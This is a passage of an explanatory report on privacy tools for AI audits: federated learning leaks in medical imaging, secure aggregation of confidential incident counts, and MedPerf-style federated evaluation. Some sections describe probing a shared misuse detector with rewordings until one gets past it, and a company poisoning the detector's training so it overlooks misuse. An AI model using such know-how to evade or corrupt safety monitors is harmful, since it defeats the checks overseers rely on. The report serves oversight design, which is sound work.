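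The most alarming possibility is reconstruction, in which someone who sees an update works out an image or text that would have produced it. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested when this works on images. They assumed a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from each institution's update. They computed most updates from a single image, which makes reconstruction easier. Even so, it failed on most modern networks in their standard form. One such network leaked partially, but adding a second image to the batch stopped the leak. Reconstruction succeeded mainly with older network designs, with networks adapted to small images, or when institutions trained with certain layers set for using the model rather than training it.

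This is less reassuring for hospitals than it sounds. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical imaging set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They tested only one target image in each setting. They also left out attackers who already have good statistical knowledge of what the hidden images look like. Such attackers can do considerably better.

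Someone may also learn that a particular record was in the training data without reconstructing it, which can reveal a diagnosis if, for example, everyone in the dataset has the same disease. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of leak on a model trained on data from four centres to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Reconstruction recovered only coarse anatomy, with nothing that could identify a patient. But the membership test scored between 0.92 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The attacker in this test already had the scans and wanted to know whether a given centre had trained on them, so the result is an upper bound.

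Secure aggregation lowered the membership scores to between 0.23 and 0.56 without making the synthetic scans worse. Raggio and colleagues call this close to random, which is fair for most of the range. But 0.23 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77. With so few patients, the low score may be noise.

Written records are also at risk. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended reconstruction to language models, whose updates may expose sensitive text. The results on images provide little evidence of how often this would succeed.

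Uncertainty about leaks can end a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the locally trained weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, so tests on images could not have settled whether its weights leaked patient information.

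### What the defences cost

Some precautions have few drawbacks. Institutions can use modern network designs and compute each update from many records. Secure aggregation leaves the average unchanged apart from rounding, so it has little or no effect on accuracy, though it adds computation and messages. Yet 36 of the 68 cancer-imaging studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed used no privacy protection beyond keeping the data local.

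Differential privacy costs more. During training, an institution limits how far any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies of the method. They found that models usually stayed clinically acceptable at a privacy budget ε of about 10, but often lost a lot of accuracy at about 1. Four of the studies in their review show how much the cost varies:

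| Records | Accuracy without noise | With weaker privacy | With stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 93% | 91% (ε = 10) | 85% (ε = 1) |
| Brain MRI scans | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Recordings of speech | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Photographs of skin | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | about 43% (ε = 3) |

The privacy guarantee is weak at ε = 10, the setting where the loss of accuracy is tolerable. One record can change a result's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, although the noise may still defeat known attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that accuracy falls more when datasets are small or varied, and several studies reported larger losses for some patient groups than for others. Many of the 74 studies trained on pooled data, so the loss of accuracy in a federation could be different.

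### Why an audit cannot simply borrow the method

A frontier developer that used ordinary federated learning to train a model with outside institutions would have to give them its weights. The participants could not start from their own models instead, because averaging works properly only when everyone starts from the same weights.

Shi and colleagues describe newer variants of federated learning that freeze most of a large model and train only a small added part, so the institutions exchange far fewer numbers. But an institution still has to run the frozen part to work out its update, and ordinarily needs a copy to do so. Another method in their review, SplitAVG, divides the network in two and keeps one part on the server. A developer might be able to use this method to keep most of a frontier model on its own servers.

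Even a perfect version of federated learning would be unsuitable for an audit, because an audit is meant to establish how one particular set of weights behaves, and training changes the weights. In the biology test, a round of training on the 1,000 prompts would contaminate the test and produce a different model from the one on sale. The update might also reveal some of the prompts to the developer. The auditor needs the model to answer the prompts while its weights stay fixed. This is closer to federated evaluation, in which institutions test a finished model on their own data and return the scores.

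### Training a misuse detector together

Federated learning makes more sense when the institutions want to build a model that all of them are allowed to have. Suppose three AI developers keep records of conversations in which people tried to use their chatbots for cyberattacks. All three want a better misuse detector, a small model that flags such conversations. None can share the records, which contain customers' private messages, details of the company's safeguards and sometimes working attack code. Serious cases are rare, so each developer has seen only some of the methods people use. Hospitals that each have a few glioblastoma patients are in a similar position.

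The developers could train the detector by federated averaging without involving their chatbots' weights. Each would receive a copy of the detector and would have to guard it from outsiders, because anyone with a copy could try different wordings until one got past it.

The brain-tumour study suggests how the companies would need to prepare. Before training, they would have to agree on what counts as misuse, write a guide with examples of borderline cases, and put their records into the same format. If one company labelled a request for help with a password-cracking tool as an attack and another labelled it as legitimate security work, the detector would learn from contradictory examples. The companies should also leave at least one institution out of the training and test the detector there, since a good score on the participants' records may not carry over to a new chatbot with different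 users.

They would also have to decide how much influence each company should have. If they weighted them by number of incidents, and the companies had 100, 300 and 600, the largest would have 60% of the influence, and the detector might do badly on attacks that only the smallest had seen. The number of records is also sensitive, because the server would learn from it how many incidents each company has had. The server can compute the weighted average without the separate numbers, because secure aggregation can supply the two totals it needs: the sum of each company's model weights multiplied by its number of records, and the total number of records.

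A group of auditors could use the same method to train a grader, a model that scores other models' answers, for example by judging whether an answer to a biology prompt gives usable help. Each auditor would contribute answers that its experts had marked in earlier private tests. The finished grader is a bigger worry than the training updates. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, warns that a large language model can memorise its training records, which someone may recover with well-chosen prompts. A grader that had memorised the auditors' material could leak their tests to anyone allowed to use it. McWeeney recommends checking for memorisation before and after the federated training.

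Institutions with plenty of records should first try training separate detectors and combining their verdicts, as the brain-tumour researchers did with the models from their four largest sites. If this simpler method works as well as joint training, the institutions can avoid dozens of rounds of coordination. A small company with a few dozen incidents has more to gain from joint training, but the noise added for differential privacy also does the most damage when records are few.

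### Whether spreading out the training makes it harder to oversee

One objection to federated learning is that it could weaken oversight of AI. A regulator can inspect a single data centre, but would have no one place to inspect a training run split among many sites, perhaps in several countries. McMahan and colleagues designed their algorithm to work over slow connections, which could also help a developer who wanted to spread a large run across many sites. The medical evidence does not show how practical this would be for a frontier model, which needs far more computing power at each site than a tumour detector. The objection is weaker for a small misuse detector, because anyone could train one on a single machine.

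The detector would also be hard to oversee, since nobody could read all the records used to train it. Raggio and colleagues simulated a centre that mixed noise into its scans. When the noise was heavy and the server averaged the centres' weights, that one centre made the shared model useless. Using the median of the centres' values for each weight instead of the mean restored most of the performance in most cases. The median was less dependable against slight noise, which can look like normal variation between hospitals. A company that wanted the detector to overlook some kind of misuse on its own service would presumably make only slight changes to its records.

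Privacy protections can make this kind of cheating harder to catch, because secure aggregation prevents the server from handling each institution's update separately, which it must do to take a median or look for a suspicious update. The members could run the server's software in an enclave, as the brain-tumour federation did, and have it check the separate updates without showing them to anyone, but they would then have to trust the enclave.

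It may also be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. McWeeney, drawing on early work for a US National Cancer Institute network, found that medical centres in a federation often lack a shared way to make decisions and assign accountability. McWeeney proposes that a committee of site representatives approve the framework and oversee all the modelling. For sensitive data, system administrators must be vetted, and everyone gets only the permissions their role requires. If the model is also high-risk, homomorphic encryption or differential privacy is required. McWeeney offers these as illustrative guides and has not validated them.

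An auditor asked to rely on a jointly trained detector could request the records such a committee would keep of who could approve code, which privacy settings applied, and how the model scored at each institution in each round. Scores like these eventually exposed the faulty outlines in the brain-tumour study. Pati and colleagues had been checking them by hand, and now recommend automatic alerts at each site that warn when its results are unusually low.

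## Adding up confidential figures: secure aggregation

Regulators and auditors sometimes need only a total, such as the number of serious incidents across the leading AI developers last quarter, not each developer's count. The developers could compute that total with secure aggregation, the protocol that hides each hospital's model update in federated learning, because it can add up other kinds of numbers too.

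Reliable totals of this kind are scarce. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that no central database of AI incidents existed when the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called for a national one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, says that each developer has detailed logs of its own failures but cannot see other companies' logs. Academic and nonprofit groups track incidents across companies, but they rely on public information, which is biased and lacks detail.

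### Masks that cancel out

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known protocol for federated learning on mobile phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its own figure and the other subtracts it. The masked figures look random, but the masks cancel when a server adds all the figures.

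Suppose developers A, B and C had 12, 30 and 7 incidents. A and B agree on a mask of 400, A and C on 250, and B and C on 610. They calculate modulo 1,000, meaning they keep only the last three digits of a result and add 1,000 if it is negative.

| Developer | Incidents | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 400 + 250 | 662 |
| B | 30 | − 400 + 610 | 240 |
| C | 7 | − 250 − 610 | 147 |
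| Total | 49 | 0 | 1,049, which is 49 modulo 1,000 |

The server cannot work back from 662 to 12, because any count from 0 to 999 could have given 662 with suitable masks. B and C could reveal A's count by telling the server the masks they share with A. But they could also reveal it without the masks, by subtracting their own counts from the total.

The modulus has to be larger than any total the group could reach. If the developers had 1,049 incidents in total, the server would still get 49.

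The developers can agree on their masks without meeting. Each creates a private key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys around. A combines its private key with B's public key, B combines its private key with A's public key, and both get the same secret number, which the server cannot work out from the public keys alone. A and B then feed this number into a generator that produces as many random-looking masks as they need. One short secret is enough to mask a single count, a table with 50 categories of incident, or a model update with a million numbers.

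A dishonest server could replace the participants' public keys with its own and pose as all the other participants. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have participants sign their messages with keys registered in a trusted directory. Setting up such a directory is inconvenient for millions of phones, but a few developers who know each other could do it easily.

### When a participant drops out

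Suppose C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection before sending its number. The server has 662 + 240 = 902, which still includes the masks 250 and 610. A and B could reveal those two masks, and the server would subtract 860 to get 42, the correct total for A and B. But in a large group, some participants who should reveal a mask may also have disconnected, and the server would then need another round of repairs.

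Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this with secret sharing. Before anyone sends a figure, each participant splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other participant. Any group of a chosen size, called the threshold, can reconstruct the key, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

When the threshold is two, the method uses a straight line. To share the secret 5, C picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. It then gives out the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Anyone with two of the points can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 5, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines, and real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

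After C drops out, the others send the server their shares of C's key. The server uses these shares to rebuild the missing masks and removes them from the total.

This repair creates a new danger if C was only slow. When its 147 finally arrives, the server already knows C's masks, so it can compute 147 + 250 + 610 = 1,007 and read off C's count of 7. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out. To prevent this, every participant adds one more mask, which it shares out in the same way as its key. If C's extra mask is 305, it sends 452 instead of 147. The others will help the server remove C's pairwise masks if C has dropped out, or its extra mask if C is still there, but never both. A server that falsely claimed C had dropped out would get 452 + 250 + 610 = 1,312, or 312, and could not recover C's count without the 305.

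*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists the protocol's five rounds as key advertising, key sharing, masked input collection, consistency checks and unmasking. The consistency check prevents a dishonest server from collecting both kinds of share by telling A that C had dropped out and telling B that C had not. The participants sign the list of survivors they received and check one another's signatures.

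If the server may be colluding with some participants, Bonawitz and colleagues set the threshold just above two-thirds of the group. For six developers the threshold is five, so the protocol can tolerate one company dropping out and one colluding with the server. A small group may not need such a complex protocol. *FederBoost* (2020), a system for training models across institutions, assumes its participants are large organisations that will not drop out midway, so it uses a much simpler one.

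### Costs and single-message designs

Bonawitz and colleagues tested their protocol with 500 simulated participants, each sending 100,000 numbers. Each participant needed 0.85 seconds of computing time. The server's time rose from 2 seconds with no dropouts to 62 seconds when 10% of participants dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did, because the server had to rebuild the masks between each missing participant and all the remaining ones. The tested version left out the defences against a dishonest server, which the researchers expected to add only slight overhead.

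Six developers reporting one count each would hardly notice the cost. By the researchers' formula, each company would exchange about 1.2 kilobytes of data.

The overhead matters much more for phones. In *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues made each participant's work grow far more slowly with the size of the group, but participants still had to wait for each other. In an example from *Willow*, by Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), 10 phones check in per second. Gathering 10,000 phones then takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have gone offline by then.

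*Willow* and *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) avoid this by having each phone send a single message whenever it is ready. In *Willow*, each phone encrypts its numbers with its own key, using a method that lets the server add up the encrypted numbers without reading them. A small committee then helps the server obtain a key that decrypts only the total. For 100,000 numbers, a phone uploads less than 500 kilobytes and the server spends about 0.4 seconds on each phone. But users have to trust that most of the committee is honest and will not collude with the server.

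Google announced a system with single messages and committees on 27 May 2026. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that the system also runs the server's part of the protocol inside an enclave. Attestation shows participants that the enclave is running the published code, and the encryption protects individual figures even if someone breaks into the enclave. Google plans to use the system with SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content, to measure how well its classifiers work without seeing what is on anyone's phone. The announcement gives no figures for speed or scale.

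Such designs are still changing. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies and closes a gap in *Willow*'s security proof. It also makes it much less work to check that the server has added the messages correctly. The check takes less than a second for 8 million participants. AI developers filing quarterly figures do not need this capacity, so they might prefer the older protocol, which researchers have had longer to examine.

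### Totals that competitors have already computed

The best precedent for rival companies adding up confidential figures is a study of pay in Boston. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure wage gaps using employers' own payroll data. Companies supported the idea but worried about lawsuits, and no third party was willing to hold the raw data. Boston University offered to add up the figures without seeing them.

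Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes the university's method, which is simpler than pairwise masks. Each company adds a large random number to each of its pay totals. It sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent body, which passes on only their sum. If developers A, B and C did this with random numbers of 120, 530 and 305, the university would receive 132, 560 and 312, which add up to 4 modulo 1,000. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers, 955, modulo 1,000 gives 49 again.

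Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that in 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, black women 52 cents and Hispanic women 49 cents. The gender gap was larger than official statistics had suggested.

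The project took two years to launch. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, found that computing was a small part of the work, and that most of the effort went into explaining the method to companies and building something that worked with a web browser and a spreadsheet. They also point out that the university and the council could in theory have combined what they held and read every company's figures. The companies relied on the risk to both bodies' reputations to deter them from doing this. A regulator and an independent auditor could play the same two roles for AI developers, but a developer that distrusted both might insist on pairwise masks.

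Mistakes were hard to correct. A company could resubmit its spreadsheet while a session was open, usually for two weeks, but Lapets and colleagues say that recovering from a wrong entry is often impossible because nobody can see the individual figures. In a related project, nine firms added up their spending with minority-owned businesses, and one firm's figure was above the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team raised the limit partway through without seeing the figure, though they learned that it was above the original limit.

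Massachusetts has since passed a law requiring employers with at least 100 workers to submit pay data, and it chose Boston University to build the platform. The university's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* quotes an estimate that 30 to 40% of employers took part in the first statewide run. If AI developers responded at that rate, their total would be a poor measure of the industry, especially if the companies with the worst records stayed away.

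MIT's SCRAM project is closer to AI oversight because it dealt with security incidents. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies contributed encrypted data on 50 incidents, and researchers computed which security failures had cost the most. Each company had to use its own key to help unlock the results. All seven said they blocked access to unauthorised ports, which are entry points to a network, but attacks through such ports still caused many of the expensive losses. An auditor who had only asked the companies about their safeguards would have missed this.

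### What AI developers could add up

Similar ideas are now appearing in AI policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests using anonymisation, aggregation and access controls so that organisations can share incident details without exposing proprietary or sensitive information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymising and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That is true of the arithmetic, but the two years it took in Boston suggest that persuading companies to take part would be harder.

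In August 2026, an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Members would share information about incidents by set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, and the exchange would look for common causes. Masked totals could supplement such a scheme but not replace it, because a customer whose data has leaked needs to know what happened and at which company.

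Totals would be more useful for questions about the whole industry, or about one product that many organisations use.

| Question | What each participant submits | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How many serious incidents did developers have? | A count for each agreed category | Whether one company had most of them |
| How often do people try to misuse chatbots? | Attempts detected and conversations checked | Attempts that nobody detected |
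| How much computing power went into training? | The amount used in the period | Whether a single training run passed a legal limit |
| How often does a diagnostic model fail in hospitals? | Failures and cases | Which hospitals have the most trouble with it |

Calculating a failure rate across several hospitals requires two totals, the number of failures and the number of cases. Suppose one hospital finds 4 failures in 200 cases, another finds 9 in 300, and a third finds 30 in 500. The hospitals add up failures and cases separately, and the server divides 43 by 1,000 to get a rate of 4.3%. Averaging the three hospitals' rates of 2%, 3% and 6% would give about 3.7%, which is too low because the hospital with the highest failure rate also has the most cases.

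The pooled rate hides the 6%, so each hospital could also submit a 1 if its rate is above 5% and a 0 if it is not. The total would show that one hospital has a problem without naming it, and the model's supplier could warn all three to check their results.

As in joint training, the participants have to agree on definitions beforehand, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends work on a taxonomy of incidents. Totals can also count the same event twice. If one criminal group uses both A's and B's chatbots for the same attack, both companies will report it, and the server cannot detect the overlap.

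### What a total can give away

Secure aggregation hides everything except the total, but the total may still reveal something about the individual figures. A can subtract its own 12 incidents from the 49 and learn that B and C had 37 between them. If the total is zero, everyone learns that every figure is zero.

Two overlapping totals can reveal one company's count, even in a large group. If the server publishes a total of 49 for A, B and C and another of 42 for A and B over the same period, anyone can subtract to find that C had 7. Requiring at least ten companies in every total would not prevent this, because a total for eleven companies and another for ten of them would still differ by one company's count. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the organisers publish a total and then reissue it to include a late report.

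Publishing many statistics about a small group causes similar problems. In 2024, Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* showed that the MIT project's results revealed sensitive information about individual companies, although the encryption had worked as intended. Magrefty treated the published totals as constraints and used a standard method, linear programming, to find the largest and smallest figures that a company could have submitted. Each extra total narrows that range.

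The organisers can reduce these risks by fixing the membership for each period, publishing only once, and checking every proposed statistic against those already published. They can also add noise to the totals, as Massachusetts does with its pay data, but enough noise to hide one company out of six would probably make the total too inaccurate to use. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed alternatives, such as clustering similar values and publishing summaries of the clusters.

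Organisers also need to know who the participants are. If five of six "developers" are fakes controlled by the server's operator, the operator can subtract their figures from the total to get the sixth developer's figure. *Willow* guarantees that participants' figures stay hidden except for what the total reveals, even if all but one of the participants are corrupt. That guarantee would not protect the sixth developer, because the operator can work out its figure from the total.

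### False figures

A participant can also lie. If C reports 0 incidents instead of 7, the total falls from 49 to 42 and nothing looks wrong. Arithmetic modulo 1,000 allows a more damaging lie, because entering 960 has the same effect as entering −40. If C enters 960, the sum is 12 + 30 + 960 = 1,002, which becomes 2 modulo 1,000. This hides all of C's incidents and 40 of its competitors' 42.

A range proof prevents this larger lie. It is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between agreed limits, such as 0 and 63. C can write its count as six binary digits, publish a commitment to each digit, and prove that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the number under the mask. Six binary digits cannot make 960, so C could not produce a valid proof for it. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one range proof would need more resources than the rest of their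 protocol. Cryptographers have since designed more efficient systems that limit a cheating participant to misreporting within the agreed range. But 0 is within the range, so C could still report 0 and hide its 7 incidents.

Other checks can make lying harder:

- The software can reject entries that contradict each other, such as more failures than cases.
- A developer can publish a commitment to its incident log every day and later prove that its count matches the log. This stops it from rewriting old entries, but not from leaving an incident out in the first place.
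- Someone else can sign the figure. A cloud company could sign a statement of how much computing power a developer rented, although this would miss any computers the developer owned or rented elsewhere.
- An auditor can visit a few companies at random and compare their submissions with their internal records.

Even with all of these checks, the count may be wrong. Incidents that nobody at the company noticed will not be in the log, so a developer that monitors its systems poorly may honestly report a lower number than a careful competitor. Random visits are probably the most useful of these checks, because the auditor can ask how the company looks for incidents as well as how many it found. But they require the company to show the auditor the records that secure aggregation was supposed to keep private.

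A participant can also make the total wrong without lying about its count. If C subtracts 611 instead of 610, the total will be off by one. A larger error will make the total obviously absurd, but the server may be unable to tell who caused it, a problem Bonawitz and colleagues did not solve.

### Hidden updates and poisoning

In joint training, a participant can poison the shared model by sending harmful updates, and secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting each participant's updates separately.

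Range proofs limit the damage. If ten companies have equal influence and every number in an update must lie between −1 and 1, one company can change the average by at most 0.2. But an attacker could stay within the limits and make small changes in every round.

Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that if the result is obviously malformed, the server can discard it and run the protocol again with different participants. This works well with thousands of phones. With six companies, repeating the same round without one of them would reveal that company's update as the difference between the two totals. The companies could instead split into two groups of three and compare the subtotals. This would show which group contained the odd update, but each company's update would be combined with only two others instead of five.

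### Why a total cannot clear one developer

A regulator could use masked totals to find out whether incidents are becoming more common or which kinds of failure deserve attention first, but not to decide whether C's model is safe to release. If the regulator knows only that the three developers had 49 incidents in total, C may have had none or all of them. Revealing C's own count would remove the privacy that persuaded C to take part, and the regulator would still have to rely on C to report it truthfully. To certify one developer, an auditor has to test that developer's model or inspect its records.

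## Sending the evaluation to where the data is held

An auditor can test a model on private records, or inspect the records themselves, without receiving a copy. In federated evaluation, each hospital receives the finished model, runs it on its own records and returns only the scores. In remote execution, which the Dailymotion study used, the auditor writes a program, and the owner of the data approves and runs it.

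Both are simpler than federated learning because nobody retrains a model. Federated evaluation also puts patients' privacy at less risk because, as Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, scores contain far less information than model updates. A hospital can also disconnect from the network while the test runs, which makes it easier to know exactly what leaves the hospital.

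### How MedPerf runs a test

MedPerf is an open-source platform for federated evaluation from MLCommons, a nonprofit best known for its benchmarks of AI hardware. A benchmark committee, which may include regulators, clinicians and patients' representatives, writes each test. Developers supply models and hospitals supply data. MLCommons runs a central server that records who tested what but stores no models or patient records.

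The programs travel in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run on someone else's computer. A test proceeds as follows:

1. The committee defines the clinical task, the patients to include, the way experts should label their records and the method of scoring. It registers three containers: one prepares the data, one holds an example model and one calculates the scores. A MedPerf administrator approves the benchmark.
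2. A developer packages its model in the same format and registers it. The software checks that the model works with the benchmark, and the committee decides whether to admit it.
3. Each hospital labels its records and runs the preparation container, which converts them to a common format, looks for corrupted files and calculates summary statistics. The hospital registers a description of the dataset and keeps the records.
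4. The hospital downloads the model, reviews it and approves the run. The model makes its predictions on the hospital's computers, and the scoring container compares them with the experts' labels.
5. Someone at the hospital inspects the scores and decides whether to upload them. The committee's rules determine who may see the combined results.

A model sent to a hospital could contain malicious code, so the hospital has to protect itself. The original design, described in *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), gave new code no network access and only limited access to the hospital's files. Developers and hospitals also register hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Altering the file changes its hash, so a hospital can use the hash to check that it has downloaded the model the developer registered.

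A hospital usually has to negotiate an agreement before it shares data, which often takes several months. MedPerf's designers hope to replace much of this negotiation with standard terms. MLCommons says that researchers can evaluate several models at the same group of hospitals "in hours instead of months". That may be true once the hospitals have everything working, but getting to that point took weeks in the platform's largest published trial.

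### Forty-one models at 32 institutions

The trial was part of the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 41 models on 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. The tests drew on the network behind the 71-site training study. Five of the models were new entries and 36 came from an earlier competition. The developers had trained all the models on pooled data, so only the evaluation was federated.

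The models did well on average. The top-ranked model had a median Dice score (where 1 is a perfect match) above 0.9 at most institutions, while human experts who outline the same tumour agree with one another at about 0.83. But most of the models did noticeably worse at several institutions, and the best model failed badly on some patients even where the median was high.

The leading models scored about the same at any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among them would therefore learn more from testing one on its own scans than from studying the ranking.

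Zenk and colleagues examined some of the failures on scans they held centrally. The top model had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, missed a small patch of tumour away from the main one, and marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue. Failures also occurred at institutions that had supplied training data, so the model's unfamiliarity with a hospital's scans does not fully explain them. The organisers could not investigate the failures on most of the scans, because the hospitals had shared neither the images nor much information about the patients and scanners. Federated evaluation can therefore show that a model fails at a hospital without letting anyone outside the hospital find out why.

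### What an average conceals

*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in brain-tumour tests on MedPerf, one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. If the first institution had tested 900 scans and the second 100, the combined accuracy would be 91.8%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
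| Correct | 855 | 63 | 918 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 63% | 91.8% |

A regulator who required 90% would approve the model, although it gets more than a third of hospital B's scans wrong.

Giving each hospital equal weight would lower the average to 79% and expose the problem. The FeTS organisers weighted institutions equally in their ranking for a similar reason, to stop those with the most patients from dominating it. But equal weighting works less well with more hospitals. If nine hospitals score 95% and a tenth scores 63%, the equally weighted average is 91.8% again. An auditor should therefore ask for every site's score, or at least the lowest score and the number of patients it is based on.

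The number of patients matters because small sites can produce bad scores by chance. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting two or more scans wrong out of ten. If 32 hospitals tested ten scans each, about three would report an accuracy of 80% or less even if the model worked equally well everywhere. Chance cannot explain hospital B's result, since the margin of error for 63 out of 100 is about 9.5 percentage points.

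### Weeks of setup and faulty labels

Running all 41 models on 100 patients in the FeTS trial took only 86 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model per patient, but setting up the software at every site took several weeks. The organisers diagnosed faults from log files, emails and video calls, and Zenk and colleagues describe communication as a primary bottleneck. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organisers converted every entry to another format. Five institutions could run only some of the models, and several sites reported that older entries were incompatible with their graphics processors.

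The experts' labels were also less reliable than the organisers had hoped. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share the scans of 1,201 patients. One of the organisers looked through them and found major labelling errors in 125, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the expert had marked blood as tumour. Excluding the faulty cases did not significantly change the results, possibly because the training data contained similar mistakes. In an ordinary federated evaluation, nobody outside the hospitals would have seen the errors.

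A hospital could find many such errors itself by running a good model and checking the scans on which the model and the expert disagree most. In the FeTS data, the 20% of scans with the worst agreement contained 54% of the faulty labels. Checking only those scans would miss almost half of the faulty labels. It could also make the model look better than it is, because the hospital would correct labels only where the model had scored badly.

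Many of the hospitals' experts labeled scans by correcting automatically drawn outlines. An expert in a hurry may leave a model's mistake in place, and a similar model would then get credit for repeating it. MLCommons is running a larger follow-up study, FeTS 2.0, which 51 institutions had joined by August 2024. It has considered having a central pool of experts label scans remotely, which would make the labels more consistent but would require hospitals to let outsiders see the images.

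### Keeping the model secret from the hospital

In the basic version of MedPerf, the hospital receives a working copy of the model, which it could try to reverse-engineer. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledged this risk in 2023 and listed protection for models as still in development. The standard terms would forbid reverse-engineering, but only by contract. A copy can endanger patients as well as the developer's business, because someone may be able to reconstruct some of the model's training records from it. Researchers who enter a competition may accept these risks, but a frontier developer would not send its weights to 32 hospitals.

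Karargyris and colleagues also planned for models that outsiders can use only through an API, such as GPT-4. For these models, the container would hold a small program that sends the hospital's records to the model and collects its answers. This keeps the weights safe, but the records go to the company that hosts the model, and the hospital has to trust the company's guarantee that it complies with health-privacy law.

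A version of MedPerf that protects both the patient data and the model became available in August 2026. It runs on Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for running programs inside enclaves. Mitchell reports that the hospitals, the other participants and Google cannot see either the patient data or the model's code during the test. The enclave must attest that the approved program is running on the intended hardware before it receives any patient data. Medical imaging models usually need graphics processors, so the system combines Intel processors with Nvidia H100 graphics processors that have their own protection.

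Bennett Hillenbrand of MLCommons had explained the purpose at a workshop shortly before the launch, identifying three interests that conflict in such a test: the hospital's duty of privacy, the developer's intellectual property and the integrity of the benchmark, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026). Frontier audits involve the same conflict, except that the auditor's prompts need protection instead of patients' scans. Later in August, Google announced the double-blind test of its Gemini model. Isaac and colleagues explain that this test also ran on Confidential Space. OpenMined says that some of the secret prompts came from MLCommons, the organisation behind MedPerf, so MLCommons has now taken part in both medical and frontier tests.

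The new version has a drawback for hospitals. The enclave is in Google's data centre, so the scans presumably have to leave the hospital, though encrypted. A hospital whose rules forbid this would have to use the original version and find developers willing to send it their models. Hospitals may also want to limit what happens to their data in the enclave. MLCommons has explored using enclaves to enforce such limits automatically, by checking each computation against the data owner's rules.

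### Searching a language model's training data

Remote execution is useful when the auditor has a question about the data. For example, a developer may say that it has removed dangerous biology from its models' training text. The developer will not publish the text, and testing the finished model is an indirect way to check the claim.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried out such an audit with OpenMined. The auditor had to find out whether a training dataset contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These are fairly harmless and stood in for the pathogens a real audit would look for. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted the dataset, which was not public and held more than 200,000 documents. Most of it was ordinary web text, and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied a private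 collection with a lot of material on the chosen topics.

The auditor used PySyft, as the researchers at Dailymotion had. The auditor wrote a search program, tested it on mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes. EleutherAI then ran the program on the real documents, inspected the results and released only a summary to the auditor.

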